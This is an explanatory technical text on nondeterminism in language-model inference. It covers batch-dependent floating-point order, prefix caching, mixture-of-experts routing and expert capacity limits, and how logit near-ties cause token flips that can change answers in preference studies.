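Some attention kernels add numbers in an order that depends on how many tokens are cached, because they process the cached keys and values separately from the new ones. Thinking Machines describe one in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. The cached tokens take up two and a half blocks and the new ones one and a half, so the kernel needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. If nothing were cached, the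 same 128 tokens would fill exactly four blocks. The block boundaries would fall in different places, so the kernel would add the numbers in a different order.

The questions in a preference study often share a long opening instruction. Many servers keep the cache for such an opening and reuse it when the next prompt starts the same way, which is called prefix caching. The first question of a study may then run with an empty cache and its repetition with a partly filled one, so rounding can differ between the two runs even if nobody else is using the server.

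Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, tested the extreme version of this difference by switching the cache off. In fp16, three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters showed 100 percent divergence between cached and uncached runs on school mathematics problems, even with greedy decoding. In fp32, the token flips disappeared. The experiment shows that the order of addition in this part of the model is enough to change the text, although it doesn't compare two ordinary runs, because servers normally leave the cache on.

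Ordinary software tests miss these differences because they accept any result close enough to a reference. Bao and colleagues examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents. The developers had judged these kernels by speed and approximate correctness. Of the 83 kernels that process several independent inputs, 19 gave different results for the same input when its batch changed.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

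The Thinking Machines test that produced 80 different texts from 1,000 runs shows how much this can matter. The prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and the model was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is a borough of New York City, so both versions are true and only the wording differs. A researcher who compared whole texts would count this as a difference, even though scoring only the birthplace would show perfect agreement.

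The split at token 103 also explains little of the variety. Only 8 completions took the rarer branch, so at least 72 of the 80 distinct texts came from completions that had all agreed on Queens and diverged later. Thinking Machines don't report whether any of the later splits changed a fact. They tested a single prompt and don't give the batch sizes, so 80 is an example rather than a typical figure.

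With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. (A later section covers how these kernels work and their drawbacks.) This result fits the batch explanation well, but it doesn't by itself rule out random thread order, since replacing the kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in them. To rule that out, an experiment has to keep the same kernels and change only the batch.

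### The same input, run alone twice

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this in the comparison described earlier. They ran each text alone twice, then in a batch, and they call the second solo run an identity control. In one fp16 test of 32,640 steps with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the batch of 32 flipped 62 tokens and the control flipped none.

Something the batch introduced must have caused the 62 flips, because the control rules out run-to-run variation in the machine itself.

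They then varied text length and batch size together, using an instruction-tuned version of the model in bf16. The table gives the share of steps at which the logit gap differed at all when a text was run in a batch instead of alone.

| Batch size | 256 tokens | 288 tokens | 320 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.8% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 0% |
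| 32 | 54.8% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

About 55 percent of steps change at most of these settings, but none change at length 512. The library evidently happened to add in the same order for one text of 512 tokens as for 8, 16 or 32 of them, though nobody had designed the software to be batch-invariant at that length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call this accidental batch invariance and present it as a warning rather than a remedy, since they haven't tested whether it holds for other models, GPUs or software versions.

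The T4, an older NVIDIA GPU, has no native support for bf16, and the substitute code it ran also happened to be batch-invariant. An Apple machine gave bit-identical results at every shape tested. Someone who checked for nondeterminism only on one of these machines, or only with texts of 512 tokens, would wrongly conclude that the model has none.

### Why a flip rate needs its batch size and length

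In the bf16 comparison described earlier, batching changed the logit gap at about half of the steps but flipped only about 1 percent of the tokens, because most changes are too small to reverse the order of the two leading tokens. A token can flip only at a step where the gap has changed, so a setting where batching never changes the gap has a flip rate of exactly zero, whatever the model and however close its two leading tokens are.

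A figure such as "this model flips 1 percent of its tokens" therefore depends on the test as well as the model. In the table, at a batch size of 8 or 16, the same model is perfectly repeatable when the text length is 512 but changes at more than half of its steps when the length is 384. At a batch size of 32, it is perfectly repeatable at both lengths.

Results also depend on which batches an experiment compares. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compare a text alone with the same text in a batch, which usually means a large change of shape. When Cooper and colleagues repeated whole benchmark runs on one GPU in bf16, the logit gap was bit-identical at 95 to 99 percent of positions, probably because the batches stayed close to their limit of 32 most of the time. A hosted endpoint could resemble either experiment, depending on how much its load varies. Its users don't know the batch sizes, so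 any flip rate they measure describes the service at that time.

### A few arithmetic paths

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty argue that this variation is better described as a small set of arithmetic paths than as a fresh random error in every run. For a given batch shape, a kernel without atomic adds always adds in the same order and gives the same result. Many shapes also share a kernel, and therefore an order, which would explain why batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical results in their tests. A larger batch takes a different path from a single request but isn't noisier. The typical size of the disturbance varied by only 3 percent across batch sizes from 2 to 64.

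Servers reduce the number of paths further by rounding up batch sizes. Zhao and colleagues explain that during decode, a server often replays a sequence of GPU operations that it has recorded only for certain batch sizes. A batch of 31 gets one dummy token and runs as a batch of 32. For most kernels, a request then gets the same result whether the original batch size was 31 or 32.

Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, tested whether floating-point errors behave like independent random noise. The experiment multiplied random inputs by a matrix 10,000 times, each time comparing the result for an input alone with the result for the same input in a batch of 16. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, with the measured size, a different one of the 1,024 outputs should have become the highest in 1.36 percent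 of bf16 trials, but this never happened. The result counts against that model of the noise, though it comes from random matrices and not from a language model.

The evidence doesn't support Yashwanth's conclusion that the errors in different outputs are strongly correlated. That conclusion rests on the off-diagonal share of the covariance matrix, which is 9 percent in bf16 and 47 percent in fp16. But the matrix has about a million off-diagonal entries, and each is an estimate with some error. With 10,000 trials, completely independent Gaussian noise would produce a share of about 89 percent by chance. Uncorrelated errors that are usually zero and occasionally jump by a whole grid step would fit both of Yashwanth's results.

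Because changes in load switch the computation among a few paths rather than adding random noise to each request, repeated requests can share the same error. Ten identical requests sent within a minute may all run under similar load, follow the same path and produce the same letter, while an eleventh sent at a busier hour follows another path and produces a different one. The ten are then not independent observations, and their agreement is weak evidence that the answer would stay the same under a different load. Averaging may not cancel the errors either, because a server that is busy all day may follow one path nearly all the time. Long replies can vary more, since each token can be computed in a different batch.

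## Mixture-of-experts routing

Batch-dependent kernels affect every kind of language model. In a dense model, each token passes through all the weights, and a small rounding difference changes the numbers only gradually. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which replace the feed-forward block in some or all layers with many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A rounding difference can then change which experts process a token. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert accepts, so one user's tokens can displace another's even with exact arithmetic.

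### How the router works

The router is a matrix of learned weights, $W_r$. Multiplying a token's vector $x$ by it gives one score per expert, $s = xW_r$, and the router keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out the rest of the calculation for Qwen3, a family of open models. If $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer returns

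$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

A mixture-of-experts model can store far more weights than it uses for any one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

The mixing weights $g_i$ change smoothly with the scores, but the set $S$ stays the same until two experts on either side of the cutoff swap ranks and one replaces the other.

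### A near-tie between experts

Suppose a router picks two of three experts. The last column of this table follows a single number in each expert's output vector.

| | Score, run 1 | Score, run 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.4 |
| Expert 2 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.0 |
| Expert 3 | 1.199 | 1.201 | −1.0 |

In run 1, the router picks experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and the layer returns 0.69 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 1.0 = 0.59. In run 2, expert 3 scores slightly higher than expert 2, so the router picks experts 1 and 3. The weights are almost the same, but the layer returns 0.69 × 0.4 − 0.31 × 1.0 = −0.03.

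A change of 0.002 in one score, about a quarter of the gap between adjacent bf16 values at the score's magnitude, moved the output by 0.62. If the layer had mixed all three experts, the same change would have moved the output by about 0.0006, roughly a thousand times less.

Only a swap at the cutoff changes which experts are chosen. If two experts above the cutoff traded places, both would still be in the set. The expert at the cutoff also has the smallest weight of those chosen, so in a model that uses many experts per token, a swap often replaces only a small part of the output. With top-1 routing, which the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) discusses, a swap replaces the output of the only expert the token uses. Either way, the next layer receives a different vector, which can change the experts its own router chooses.

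### When an expert is full

A capacity limit gives each expert a buffer with a fixed number of places for tokens. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for one type of router in which the experts' places add up to the number of tokens times a constant. With 64 tokens, 8 experts and a constant of 1, each expert has 8 places. If every token goes to its highest-scoring expert and ten tokens have the same one, two of them don't fit. Some designs send those two to a lower-scoring expert, and others send them to no expert, which engineers call token dropping.

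The rest of the batch affects which tokens lose their place in an expert's buffer. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), a paper on image models, describes the usual procedure of its time. The router goes through the batch row by row and assigns each token to its chosen expert if that expert's buffer still has room, so earlier rows have priority. A token near the end of the batch can therefore get its highest-scoring expert in one batch but not in another where more of the earlier tokens go to that expert.

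This variation would happen even with exact arithmetic, because the batch determines which calculation the model performs. Switching to fp32 or fixing the order of addition therefore wouldn't prevent it.

Indirect evidence suggests that commonly used serving programs no longer apply capacity limits to current open models. Ma and colleagues' equations for Qwen3 contain no limit. Their method also stores the expert choices made by SGLang, a widely used serving program, and reuses them whenever the same opening text returns. They reason that the same preceding tokens should always lead to the same experts, which would be false if other requests could fill an expert's buffer. For vLLM, the evidence is the Thinking Machines experiment discussed below. None of this evidence covers the private software that commercial providers run.

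Some newer methods deliberately make the choice of experts depend on the batch. *BASE* (2026) proposes selecting experts this way to make decoding more efficient. On a server using such a method, other requests in the batch could change a token's experts even without rounding differences or a full buffer.

### The 2023 explanation for GPT-4

Users tried to explain why OpenAI's models varied at temperature zero. In the thread *A question on determinism* on the company's developer forum, one person replied that tiny floating-point differences were the cause. In August 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 152334H proposed a different cause in the post "Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE".

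The post relied on the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, which was already in circulation, and on a passage about capacity limits. Patel and Wong (2023) had described the model that way in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a July article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, and noted that OpenAI was keeping the architecture closed.

The passage came from the paper by Puigcerver and colleagues, which is about image recognition. They explain that sparse models with capacity limits route tokens in groups, and that tokens from different inputs in the same group compete for places in the experts. The model is therefore deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single sequence. The passage is part of their case for an alternative, Soft MoE, in which experts process weighted averages of all the tokens in one input.

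This passage applies to GPT-4 only if the model is a sparse mixture of experts, OpenAI's servers enforce capacity limits, the groups mix tokens from different users, and the limits take effect often enough to change replies. The passage supports only the conclusion that replies would depend on the batch if all four conditions held.

### Testing the explanation

Variation at temperature zero doesn't require sparse routing. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose outputs changed with the batch in experiments described earlier, are both dense models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book, Verma (2026) reports that switching from one library of attention kernels to another changed the text from three other dense models on 39 to 55 percent of mathematics prompts under greedy decoding. Repeated runs of one of these models with the same library differed on less than 1 percent of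 prompts. Verma also varied the batch for mixture-of-experts models but didn't log which experts the routers chose, so we can't tell from those tests how much of the variation came from routing.

A mixture-of-experts model can also be repeatable. Thinking Machines used one in its Richard Feynman test, and batch-invariant kernels made all its completions identical. There were presumably still near-ties between experts, but each router received the same bits every time, so it chose the same experts.

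The experiment is also evidence against expert capacity limits in the vLLM setup that Thinking Machines used, since batch-invariant kernels would not have prevented a full expert from dropping tokens. The test was fairly demanding because many copies of one prompt send their tokens to the same experts, which would have quickly filled any small buffers.

These results show that sparse routing is neither necessary nor sufficient for the variation, but they don't show how OpenAI served GPT-4 in 2023. A server with tight capacity limits and a server with only batch-dependent rounding would both have behaved as 152334H described. A user who sees replies change with the load can't tell the two apart, so unstable replies are not evidence that a closed model is a mixture of experts.

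### How often the chosen experts change

Most measurements of routing differences come from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and engineers adjust its weights to make the better ones more likely. One program, the inference engine, usually generates the replies, and another, the training engine, recomputes their probabilities. Both load the same weights but use different kernels. *PR2* (2026) counts three passes through the model in each training step, and each pass can pick different experts. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, the inference engine sends a token to experts 2 and 7 but the training engine sends it to experts 2 and 8, so training adjusts expert 8 for a token it did not help produce.

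Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same texts through the training engine Megatron and compared the routers' choices. Each layer's router makes one choice of experts per token, and about 10 percent of these choices differed between the engines. A typical token got a different set of experts in about six layers, and 94 percent of tokens got a different set in at least one layer.

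*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate. The two engines routed each token differently in an average of 3.69 out of 24 layers, and only 8.0 percent of tokens were routed identically in every layer. If differences occurred independently in each layer at that rate, only about 2 percent of tokens would have been routed identically throughout. The differences therefore cluster in certain tokens, as expected if a change in an early layer tends to cause others in later layers.

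Different hardware can also change which experts a model selects. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. In the first layer, before many rounding differences can build up, agreement between the two GPUs' expert choices was 99.5 percent when both used bf16. It fell to 92.9 percent when they moved only the AMD calculation to fp32. That introduced a new difference between the two calculations, so the drop doesn't mean that fp32 makes routing less stable.

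*Variational Routing* (2026) tested the routers' sensitivity by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the choice of experts became much less stable once the noise factor reached 0.005. The paper calls this noise minute, but it scales the noise by the length of the whole vector. If it adds noise of that size to every coordinate, the total noise in a vector of 2,048 numbers is about 23 percent as long as the vector, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of rounding.

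These studies all compare different engines or hardware, or use artificial noise. None measures how often the router picks different experts when someone sends the same question twice to the same server under different loads, which is the rate that matters for a repeated preference test. That rate is probably lower than the one between SGLang and Megatron, since two runs on one server share most of their kernels.

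### Replaying the experts

Ma and colleagues also tested how much the change in experts matters. Their method, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. The other rounding differences remain, so any improvement must come from matching the routing.

They measured the mismatch using KL divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. They also counted the tokens whose probability differed between the engines by more than a factor of two.

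| Model | KL divergence (thousandths), normal | With replay | Tokens per million off by more than 2×, normal | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.37 | 0.70 | 254 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.06 | 1.17 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.03 | 0.50 | 98 | 1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 17 | 0.7 |

Replay removes about half of the KL divergence in three of the models and 71 percent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but it cuts the number of large disagreements by a factor of 10 to 90. This suggests that changed experts cause most of the rare large jumps, while ordinary rounding accounts for much of the rest. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in the logits. In a dense model, the differences between engines stayed small and looked like bf16 rounding error. In a mixture of experts, most differences were just as small, but a few were very large, and these became more common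 as the engines disagreed in more layers.

A mixture of experts isn't always noisier than a dense model. Ma and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.64 thousandths for the dense Qwen3-8B, less than half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's but well above Moonlight's. Fuadi and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 7.08 thousandths between the two manufacturers' GPUs for the dense Jais 8B, but only 0.19 for OLMoE, about the same as for the dense Llama-3.1-8B.

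The effect of replay on training depends on the setup. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed after 60 steps without replay and ran for the full 180 with it. The ZAYA1 report calls replay the most important change specific to mixtures of experts for keeping training stable. But in *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38 percent and made no visible difference to the model's rewards. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that replay biases training because experts that the current router would have chosen receive no correction. They instead let the router choose freely and discard the roughly 8 percent of replies with the largest routing differences.

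When measuring preferences, rare large changes in token probability matter more than the average change. At the table's rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B without replay, about one in six replies with 700 tokens of reasoning would contain a token whose probability had changed by more than a factor of two, though not every such change alters which token is chosen.

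## From a rounding difference to a different answer

Most rounding differences leave the chosen token unchanged. A difference can change the token when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Even then, the answer may stay the same, depending on the text that follows the changed token.

### When a token flips

Suppose the leading token has a logit of $z_1$ in one run and the runner-up has $z_2$, so the logit gap is $g = z_1 - z_2$. In a second run, rounding shifts these logits by $d_1$ and $d_2$. The gap becomes

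$$g' = (z_1 + d_1) - (z_2 + d_2) = g - (d_2 - d_1)$$

and the runner-up takes the lead if $g'$ is negative, which happens when

$$d_2 - d_1 > g$$

If the leading token's logit is 0.05 above the runner-up's, the model still picks the leader when the leader's logit falls by 0.02 and the runner-up's rises by 0.02. If the two shifts are 0.03 each, the model picks the runner-up. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change which token it picks, however large the amount.

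Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, prove the same condition for a whole vocabulary. Leaving exact ties aside, the top token changes if and only if another token gains more on the leader than the gap between them. This is simple algebra, as they acknowledge, but it gives a useful safe limit. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the top token cannot change when it leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, because at worst the leader falls by $\varepsilon$ and another token rises by $\varepsilon$.

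When the chosen token flips between runs, the replacement is nearly always the second-ranked candidate. In four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, 94 to 99 percent of flips swapped the top two tokens, and the rest involved the third. In the fifth, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only 70 percent did. In about 10 percent of its flips, the token chosen in one run ranked below 50th in the other. A small rounding difference shouldn't be able to move a token that far, and Chu and colleagues offer no mechanism for it.

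### Flips at each logit gap

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty sorted the 32,640 steps of the fp16 test described earlier by logit gap.

| Logit gap | Steps | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 3,139 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4,682 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6,720 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 7,370 | 0 |
| over 2 | 8,166 | 0 |

All 62 flips fall in the lowest bin, which holds 4.3 percent of the steps. The gap never changed by more than 0.086 in the test, so most of the other steps could not have flipped. Even in the lowest bin, about 96 percent of steps kept their token, because the gap grew, stayed the same, or shrank too little to reverse the order.

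The 0.05 limit applies only to this fp16 test. Disturbances in bf16 are eight times as large. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a fine-tuned model in bf16 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, tokens flipped at gaps of up to 0.5, with a median of 0.125. Cooper and colleagues found the same median at the first token where two types of GPU disagreed in bf16. A gap of 0.125 is exactly one grid step for logits between 16 and 32, so a typical flip may involve two tokens whose stored logits were neighbouring values. When Cooper and colleagues used fp32 instead, flips were far rarer, and the median gap at the remaining flips was below 0.0001. This follows from the condition, because smaller errors can reverse only smaller gaps.

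Du and colleagues checked whether flips come from unusually large errors or unusually small gaps. They ran 100 GSM8K prompts through TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in bf16 and fp16, and 59 produced different texts. The error accumulated through the model's layers was about the same whether or not the texts diverged. The median gap, however, was about 0.00001 where texts diverged and 5.9 at matched steps in texts that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the bf16 logits were exactly tied, so a fixed tie-breaking rule picked the token. This experiment compared number formats, but the same flip condition applies to batches.

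The disturbance is also fairly constant for a given model and number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested nine possible predictors of its size, including batch size, position in the text and how widely the model spread its attention. Only the number format had a large effect, and none of the other eight changed the typical size by more than about 30 percent. Within one format, then, a step's risk depends mainly on its gap.

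The disturbance varies more between models. Chu and colleagues measured the largest shift among the top 50 logits in bf16, and its median ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also developed a remedy that rechecks every token whose gap is below a threshold, and looked for the threshold that made all their test replies repeatable. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 was enough for 97.5 percent of replies, but the last few needed a threshold of 4. Qwen2.5-7B needed 8, and the DeepSeek model needed 16. They tried only thresholds that doubled each time, so the true limits may be little more than half as high. Even so, the DeepSeek result implies a flip at a gap above 8, which is hard to explain because the largest logit shift they measured in that model was 3.88, enough to cause flips only at gaps up to 7.76. Most flips happen at near-ties, but in some models a few apparently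 happen at larger gaps.

### How common near-ties are

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap at each of 2.6 million generated tokens. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. About 1 in 100 steps had a gap below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001. In this range, the share of steps with a gap below $x$ is roughly $\rho x$, where $\rho$ is between 0.06 and 0.17.

A flip needs a disturbance $\Delta$ larger than the gap and in the right direction, which Cooper and colleagues assume happens half the time. The flip rate per step is then about

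$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\overline{|\Delta|}$$

where the bar denotes an average. Their median disturbance in bf16 was 0.063, and using it in place of the average gives a flip rate of 0.2 to 0.5 percent. The formula also implies that no level of precision short of exact agreement is completely safe. Making the rounding error ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer, but it never eliminates them.

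Chu and colleagues measured flip rates by comparing a request run in a batch with the same request run on batch-invariant kernels. Across five models and three benchmarks, the rates ranged from 0.32 percent, for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, to 1.27 percent, for Qwen2.5-7B on the programming benchmark HumanEval. They counted only the steps up to the first difference between two texts, because later mismatches may just reflect the different wording. They also found that rounding differences in the KV cache didn't grow from token to token while the two texts were still identical, but jumped by a factor of 12 to 82 at the first flip.

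The rate also depends heavily on the kind of text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found gaps below 4 at 79 to 88 percent of steps when models without instruction training processed encyclopedia articles, and the share was little lower for models with 7 billion parameters than for one with 350 million. For an instruction-tuned model answering GSM8K questions, the share was 41 percent. Several continuations are often plausible when a model processes existing prose, whereas one is usually clearly the most likely when it writes its own solution. A flip rate measured in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

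### How far token probabilities move

Fu and colleagues compared token probabilities instead of chosen tokens. They tested Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B, all in bf16, on four types of accelerator and in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each configuration, they ran ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, 50 times each. At every step, they recorded the ten most probable tokens and the difference between each token's highest and lowest probability across the runs. They stopped the comparison when any run produced a different token.

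About 90 percent of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1 percent moved by as much as 5 points. The first figure is weak evidence of stability, because roughly 90 percent of the recorded tokens had a probability below 0.1 to begin with. At most steps, only one or a few of the top ten tokens have a real chance of being chosen. When Fu and colleagues sorted the results by probability, they found substantial movement between 0.1 and 0.9 and almost none near 0 or 1. The pattern was similar for all four models and for four versions of Gemma3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters.

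The logits themselves moved by similar amounts at every level of probability. The difference comes from the formula that turns them into probabilities. With only two candidates, the leader's probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

and a small change in the gap changes $P$ by about $P(1-P)$ times that amount. If the gap grows by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, while 0.99 becomes only 0.991.

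Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect. Both results may be right, because the experiments measured different things. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a text processed alone with the same text in one batch of texts of equal length. Fu and colleagues compared 50 batches in which the other texts varied, and larger batches may have led to more different ways of doing the arithmetic.

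Fu and colleagues also suggest that researchers could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate a reply's exposure to rounding differences. A reply would be safe if every token had a probability near 1, but not if many tokens had probabilities near 0.5. They did not test such an estimate.

### Answers of one letter

The same formula shows how close to indifferent a model must be before a bare "A" or "B" can flip.

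| Logit gap | Probability of the leading option | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | upper limit for flips in the fp16 test |
| 0.125 | 0.53 | median gap at a flip in bf16 |
| 0.375 | 0.59 | larger than 99.9 percent of gap changes in the bf16 test |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | largest gap at a flip in the GSM8K test |
| 4 | 0.98 | recheck threshold for Llama-3.1-8B |

A model that gives "A" a probability of 0.95 has a gap of 2.9, so rounding would almost never change its answer, but one that gives "A" a probability of 0.52 has a gap of about 0.08 and could easily answer "B" in another run. The gaps of 0.05 and 0.375 come from prefill, the phase that also produces a single-letter answer, while the other three come from text that the models generated token by token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked one model in both phases and found that 99.9 percent of the disturbances stayed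 within the same limit in each.

The share of answers at risk depends on the questions. If a study's letter gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 2, $\rho$ would be 0.5, and Cooper and colleagues' bf16 disturbance would flip about 1.6 percent of the letters. A study that picks closely matched options would have a higher flip rate.

A model can be nearly tied between two letters even when it prefers one of the options. Suppose a model favours "A" by 2 logits whatever the options are, and prefers option X to option Y by $u$ logits. X leads by $u + 2$ when it is listed as "A" and by $u - 2$ when it is listed as "B". If the model is indifferent, $u$ is zero, and it answers "A" in both orders with a gap of 2. Near-ties occur when $u$ is close to 2 or −2, and then in only one of the two orders. In the earlier example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and money, a rounding difference would be more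 likely to change the answer at the amounts above and below $3,000 where the model stopped always answering "A" than at $3,000 itself.

A change of number format can affect even the first token. Du and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's first token differed between bf16 and fp16 on every prompt. They suspect that the model's training left it numerically unstable in bf16, but they did not test this. Chu and colleagues also measured their largest typical disturbance on a Qwen2.5-7B model, so researchers who use that model have reason to be wary of treating one-letter answers as stable.

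### How length adds up

If each step flips with probability $p$, the chance that a reply of $L$ tokens contains no flip is $(1-p)^L$. The chance that two runs diverge is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

The two ends of Chu and colleagues' range give these results:

| Tokens in the reply | Flip rate 0.3% | Flip rate 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 12% |
| 100 | 26% | 73% |
| 700 | 88% | over 99.9% |

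The formula can be checked roughly against GSM8K figures from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who don't use it themselves. Their fine-tuned model answered 256 questions both alone and in a batch of 32, with an average answer length of 119 tokens. Dividing the 197 mismatched steps they report by 256 × 119 total steps gives a flip rate of 0.65 percent. At that rate, the formula predicts that 54 percent of answers diverge, and they measured 53.8 percent. A second version of the model, trained to have fewer near-ties, had 128 mismatches and an average answer length of 121 tokens. The formula predicts that 39 percent of its answers diverge, and they measured 38.1 percent.

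The agreement may be partly luck, because the paper doesn't explain how it counts mismatches. The 197 mismatches can't be only the first in each answer, since 53.8 percent of 256 answers is about 138. Counting every position where two diverged texts differ would probably give thousands. A count of flips given the same preceding text would fit, and the formula needs that kind of count. The sample size is also unclear. Neither 53.8 nor 38.1 percent matches a whole number of answers out of 256, but they match 86 and 61 out of 160. If the 197 mismatches also came from 160 answers, the formula would predict 71 percent. However, the paper says the mismatches come from about 30,000 steps, which points to 256 answers.

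Cooper and colleagues tested the formula more broadly, on 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method. They estimated the flip rate from the measured gaps and disturbances between GPU types, then used the formula to predict how many problems would diverge. The measured share of problems that diverged ranged from 0.08 to 100 percent, and the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured value. Overprediction is unsurprising, because the formula treats all steps as equally likely to flip. If near-ties cluster in certain answers, those answers account for many of the possible flips, but each can diverge only once. Differences in answer length have a similar effect.

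The formula also applies only if the two runs follow different arithmetic paths, since runs on the same path match at any length.

### Different texts, same choice

When a model reasons before it gives its letter, the reasoning usually diverges long before the end. Cooper and colleagues found that texts from different GPUs first differed after 65 to 208 tokens on average, depending on the model and benchmark. Reasoning models are also more susceptible to rounding differences at each step. Those that Du and colleagues tested had 1.7 times as many near-ties as instruction-tuned models of the same size, and their texts agreed between formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a later version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, also reports that the top two tokens in reasoning models often have almost equal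 probabilities.

Texts that diverge can still reach the same answer. Du and colleagues compared whole texts and outcomes between bf16 and fp16:

| Model and test | Identical text | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, final number on GSM8K | 41% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, program passes or fails on HumanEval | 26.2% | 97.6% |

Of the texts that diverged, about 29 percent still reached the same outcome for TinyLlama and about 97 percent for Qwen. TinyLlama can solve very few GSM8K problems, and it could give many different wrong numbers. Qwen's programs can only pass or fail, so two quite different programs often get the same result. A forced-choice item also has two outcomes, so the Qwen test is the closer comparison, although some of the agreement on any two-way outcome is due to chance.

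On GSM8K, switching the same Qwen model from bf16 to fp16 changed whether its answer was right on 19 of 100 problems. It got 9 of them right only in bf16 and 10 only in fp16, so its overall accuracy barely changed, from 27 to 28 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 percent of the problems, changed between right and wrong on only 2 percent. A win rate could likewise stay nearly the same while individual replies change.

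Evidence from random sampling also suggests that different reasoning often leads to the same answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a test in which models answered 60 questions three times each at a temperature of 0.6. All three answers agreed on 75 percent of questions for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, and on 93 percent for a DeepSeek reasoning model on a logic benchmark. The paper attributes the second result to the model settling on its answer before it finishes reasoning. If so, later flips would change only the wording. Many flips are also harmless in themselves, like the choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in the Feynman test.

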